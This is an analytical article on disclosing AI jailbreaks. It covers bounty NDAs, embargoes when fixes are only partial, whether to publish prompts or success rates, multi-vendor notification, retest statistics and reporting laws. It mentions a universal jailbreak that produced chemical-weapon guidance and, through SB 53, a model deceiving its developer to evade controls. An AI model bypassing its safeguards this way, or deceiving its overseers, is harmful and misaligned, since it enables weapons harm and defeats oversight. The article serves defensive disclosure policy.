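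In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the safety email address of xAI, the developer of Grok. His report included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, but he received only an automated response. A developer would have to explain why such a report didn't get a human reply, though one case can't show how xAI treats reports in general. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may avoid acknowledging reports for fear of lawsuits, because a written record could later help someone prove negligence, but they give no example of this happening.

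The complaint about NDAs is better documented. Anthropic's programme on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons prohibits participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without Anthropic's consent. The agreement for OpenAI's biology bounties is similarly broad. It is unclear whether a participant may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that an NDA can legitimately prevent publication before a flaw is fixed, but these agreements continue to apply afterwards.

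They ask developers to make four changes now:

- Limit NDAs to full prompts and harmful outputs. Researchers could describe their work in general terms after a repair or an agreed period, and could tell governments and other affected developers.
- Publish the criteria for a high-severity jailbreak, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert.
- Accept reports all year and for many kinds of harm.
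- Share data about jailbreaks and repairs with other developers.

In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to accept reports, grade them, notify every affected company at once and pay researchers from a fund that the developers finance. It would also publish how often jailbreaks occur and how long fixes take.

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google doesn't consider disclosure programmes the right solution for jailbreaks because repairs require "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and prefers users to report problems inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. They also tried Google's feedback buttons and found no way to describe a technique rather than a single response. OpenAI, in a policy that Piao and colleagues quote, argued that such issues don't suit a bug bounty because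 they aren't standalone vulnerabilities that it can fix directly, though it now pays for some jailbreaks. Its argument is a much stronger reason not to pay for each bug than not to accept reports.

Anthropic has moved furthest towards what the article asks for, but only for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can report one without an NDA, publish after coordinating the date with Anthropic, and tell other vendors. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between this channel and the weapons channel to outside pressure after Fable 5's suspension. Another possible explanation is that a leaked biological jailbreak could do irreversible damage. That risk would justify keeping the prompt secret, but not the fact that someone had found it.

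Gleave and Barton-Cooper have an interest in the outcome. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments, and Barton-Cooper could earn money from paid reporting. They also overstate the case in their article when they write that people outside the bounty programmes have no safe way to report, since CERT/CC had already accepted reports of two jailbreaks in 2025. But CERT/CC couldn't make the companies answer, and most gave it no statement.

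They propose making the criteria public, but criteria detailed enough for a biologist to grade an answer could also help an attacker recognise a good one. A developer could publish the number of questions, the pass mark and the required success rate, and show the rest only to the independent expert.

### When a partial repair ends an embargo

An embargo is the period during which a researcher agrees not to publish. In ordinary software, it usually ends when a patch is available or a deadline passes. Cattell and colleagues give a machine-learning example in which researchers found a way to extract training data from ChatGPT, told OpenAI privately and published after 90 days.

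With a probabilistic control, the reporter and the developer may not agree on whether a flaw has been fixed. Suppose the developer of Example-2 retrains a classifier and the jailbreak's success rate falls from 15% to 1.5%. If attempts are independent, an attacker used to need 5 tries for a better-than-even chance of success and now needs 46. Whether that is enough depends on how well the developer limits retries.

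An embargo that lasts until the flaw is completely repaired might never end. But if any improvement ended it, the developer could make a token change and the researcher could then publish a prompt that still worked. The researcher and developer can avoid both problems by agreeing at the start on a deadline and a target for the repair. The target should cover new wordings as well as the reported one, since a classifier can learn to block one prompt while missing close variants. It is unclear what Anthropic's 99% block rate for the Amazon technique covered, which shows why the two sides should agree in advance on what the target covers.

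Under Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal, researchers could publish a general account of the flaw when the deadline passes, even if the NDA still covered the prompt. The public would learn that the flaw existed and how long the repair took, but attackers wouldn't get a working prompt.

### Publishing the prompt or only the rate

Publishing a prompt lets other researchers check the claim and customers test their own filters. But attackers can also use the prompt, even after a fix if it still works some of the time.

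Publishing an attack's success rate without the prompt is safer, but outsiders can't verify the rate. The rate alone still helps attackers, because someone who knows that a technique works 15% of the time has a reason to keep trying after three refusals. A government tester or CERT/CC could receive the prompt privately, repeat the measurement and confirm the rate. The researcher could also publish a cryptographic hash of the full report, a short code that anyone can later use to check that the text hasn't changed. This would prove that the researcher had the report when the hash was published, but not that the attack worked.

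How much detail to disclose should depend on the harm and on who can act to prevent it. A company can often protect itself from a prompt injection by limiting its agent's permissions, so it mainly needs to know which product and action are affected. Ordinary customers would have little defensive use for a jailbreak prompt that helps with biological weapons, and there is a strong case for never publishing it. Publishing prompts that produce less dangerous content is more useful, at least after the flaw is fixed.

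Publishing the prompt also spoils it as a test. Once developers have trained their classifiers on it, a high block rate shows that the classifiers have learned that example, but it is weak evidence that they would block a new one. Researchers who want to measure progress therefore need to keep some variants private.

### Notifying several vendors

A jailbreak that works on one model often works on others, and the researcher seldom knows which. In the hypothetical report, Vendor B needs the prompt. Vendor C may not be affected, and every extra recipient increases the chance of a leak, but 40 failed attempts are too few to justify excluding Vendor C. The researcher could first send Vendor C a general description and offer the prompt through a secure channel.

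Disclosure is hard to time because the companies will fix the flaw at different speeds and to different degrees. If the first company to finish announces its fix, attackers may try the technique on the others. A common publication date prevents this, as long as no company can postpone it indefinitely. Equal notice also matters. Before publishing VU#667211, CERT/CC gave X much less time to respond than most of the other companies.

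Companies that build products on someone else's model add another step to reporting. A flaw that a customer finds in a travel assistant may be the model developer's responsibility, and the customer may not know which model the assistant uses. Piao and colleagues recommend that such companies either forward reports or disclose which AI services they depend on and where to report flaws in them.

CERT/CC can already do some of this coordination. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that FLARE-AI can send reports to VINCE, CERT/CC's system for handling vulnerabilities. Specialists review each report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also issue CVE identifiers and public notes. This process doesn't require developers to fix a flaw or reveal how well a fix works.

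### Retesting after updates

Cattell and colleagues warn that a flaw fixed in one version of a model can return in a later one, so they want vendors to keep the samples from each accepted report. A developer also has to distinguish a returning flaw from the small failure rate that remained after the repair.

The jailbreak whose success rate fell from 15% to 1.5% would still succeed at least once in 20 attempts about 26% of the time, even if an update had made nothing worse. A rule that treats any success as a failed repair would therefore raise frequent false alarms. If the developer instead made 40 attempts and set the alarm at three or more successes, the test would detect a full return to 15% about 95% of the time and raise a false alarm about 2% of the time. These figures assume independent attempts, so the test should use the same mix of programs as the original report.

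Even with a 2% false alarm rate, a developer that retests 300 repaired jailbreaks on each new version would get about six false alarms each time. It could rerun the flagged cases with more attempts before delaying a release. Retests should also include some new wordings, or they will only show that the classifier still recognises the old ones.

A published rate describes a system on particular dates, and readers may still be quoting it after the developer has replaced the model. Researchers can reduce the confusion by giving the test dates with the rate and adding later results to the original report. Developers could help by announcing when they change a safeguard, so that outsiders know when to test again.

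### Legal duties before any harm

Three laws that might require a developer to report a bypass mostly apply only after something worse has happened.

The EU AI Act, which is taking effect in stages, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A researcher's successful jailbreak doesn't normally meet the definition, even if it works reliably.

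California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state. Most categories of incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It wouldn't apply to an ordinary jailbreak, in which the user deceives the model.

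The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closest, because it can apply to an attack before anyone has shown that it did damage. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of products with digital elements have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of a problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting. TechTarget notes that the duty excludes vulnerabilities patched before anyone exploits them. Manufacturers therefore don't have to report a bypass that only a researcher has demonstrated.

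The Act's coverage of AI flaws is also uncertain. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* describes the Act as setting standards for hardware and software products on the EU market. A downloadable agent with a broken permission check fits that description well, much more clearly than a hosted chatbot that can be jailbroken. Even if the Act covers the chatbot, a company could argue that a jailbreak isn't a security vulnerability, as OpenAI does when it refuses to assign CVE identifiers.

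The deadlines for reporting a covered flaw leave little time to gather statistics on it. A customer complaint or news report can make a manufacturer aware of the flaw, according to *CRA reporting obligations*, a guide by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Engineers may not be able to reproduce an unreliable attack within 24 hours, but under the Commission's guidance, quoted by TechTarget, manufacturers are expected to update their notifications as they learn more. The final report is due within 14 days after a corrective measure becomes available. For a classifier, the manufacturer would have to decide whether an update that lowers the attack's success rate from 15% to 1.5% counts as a corrective measure.
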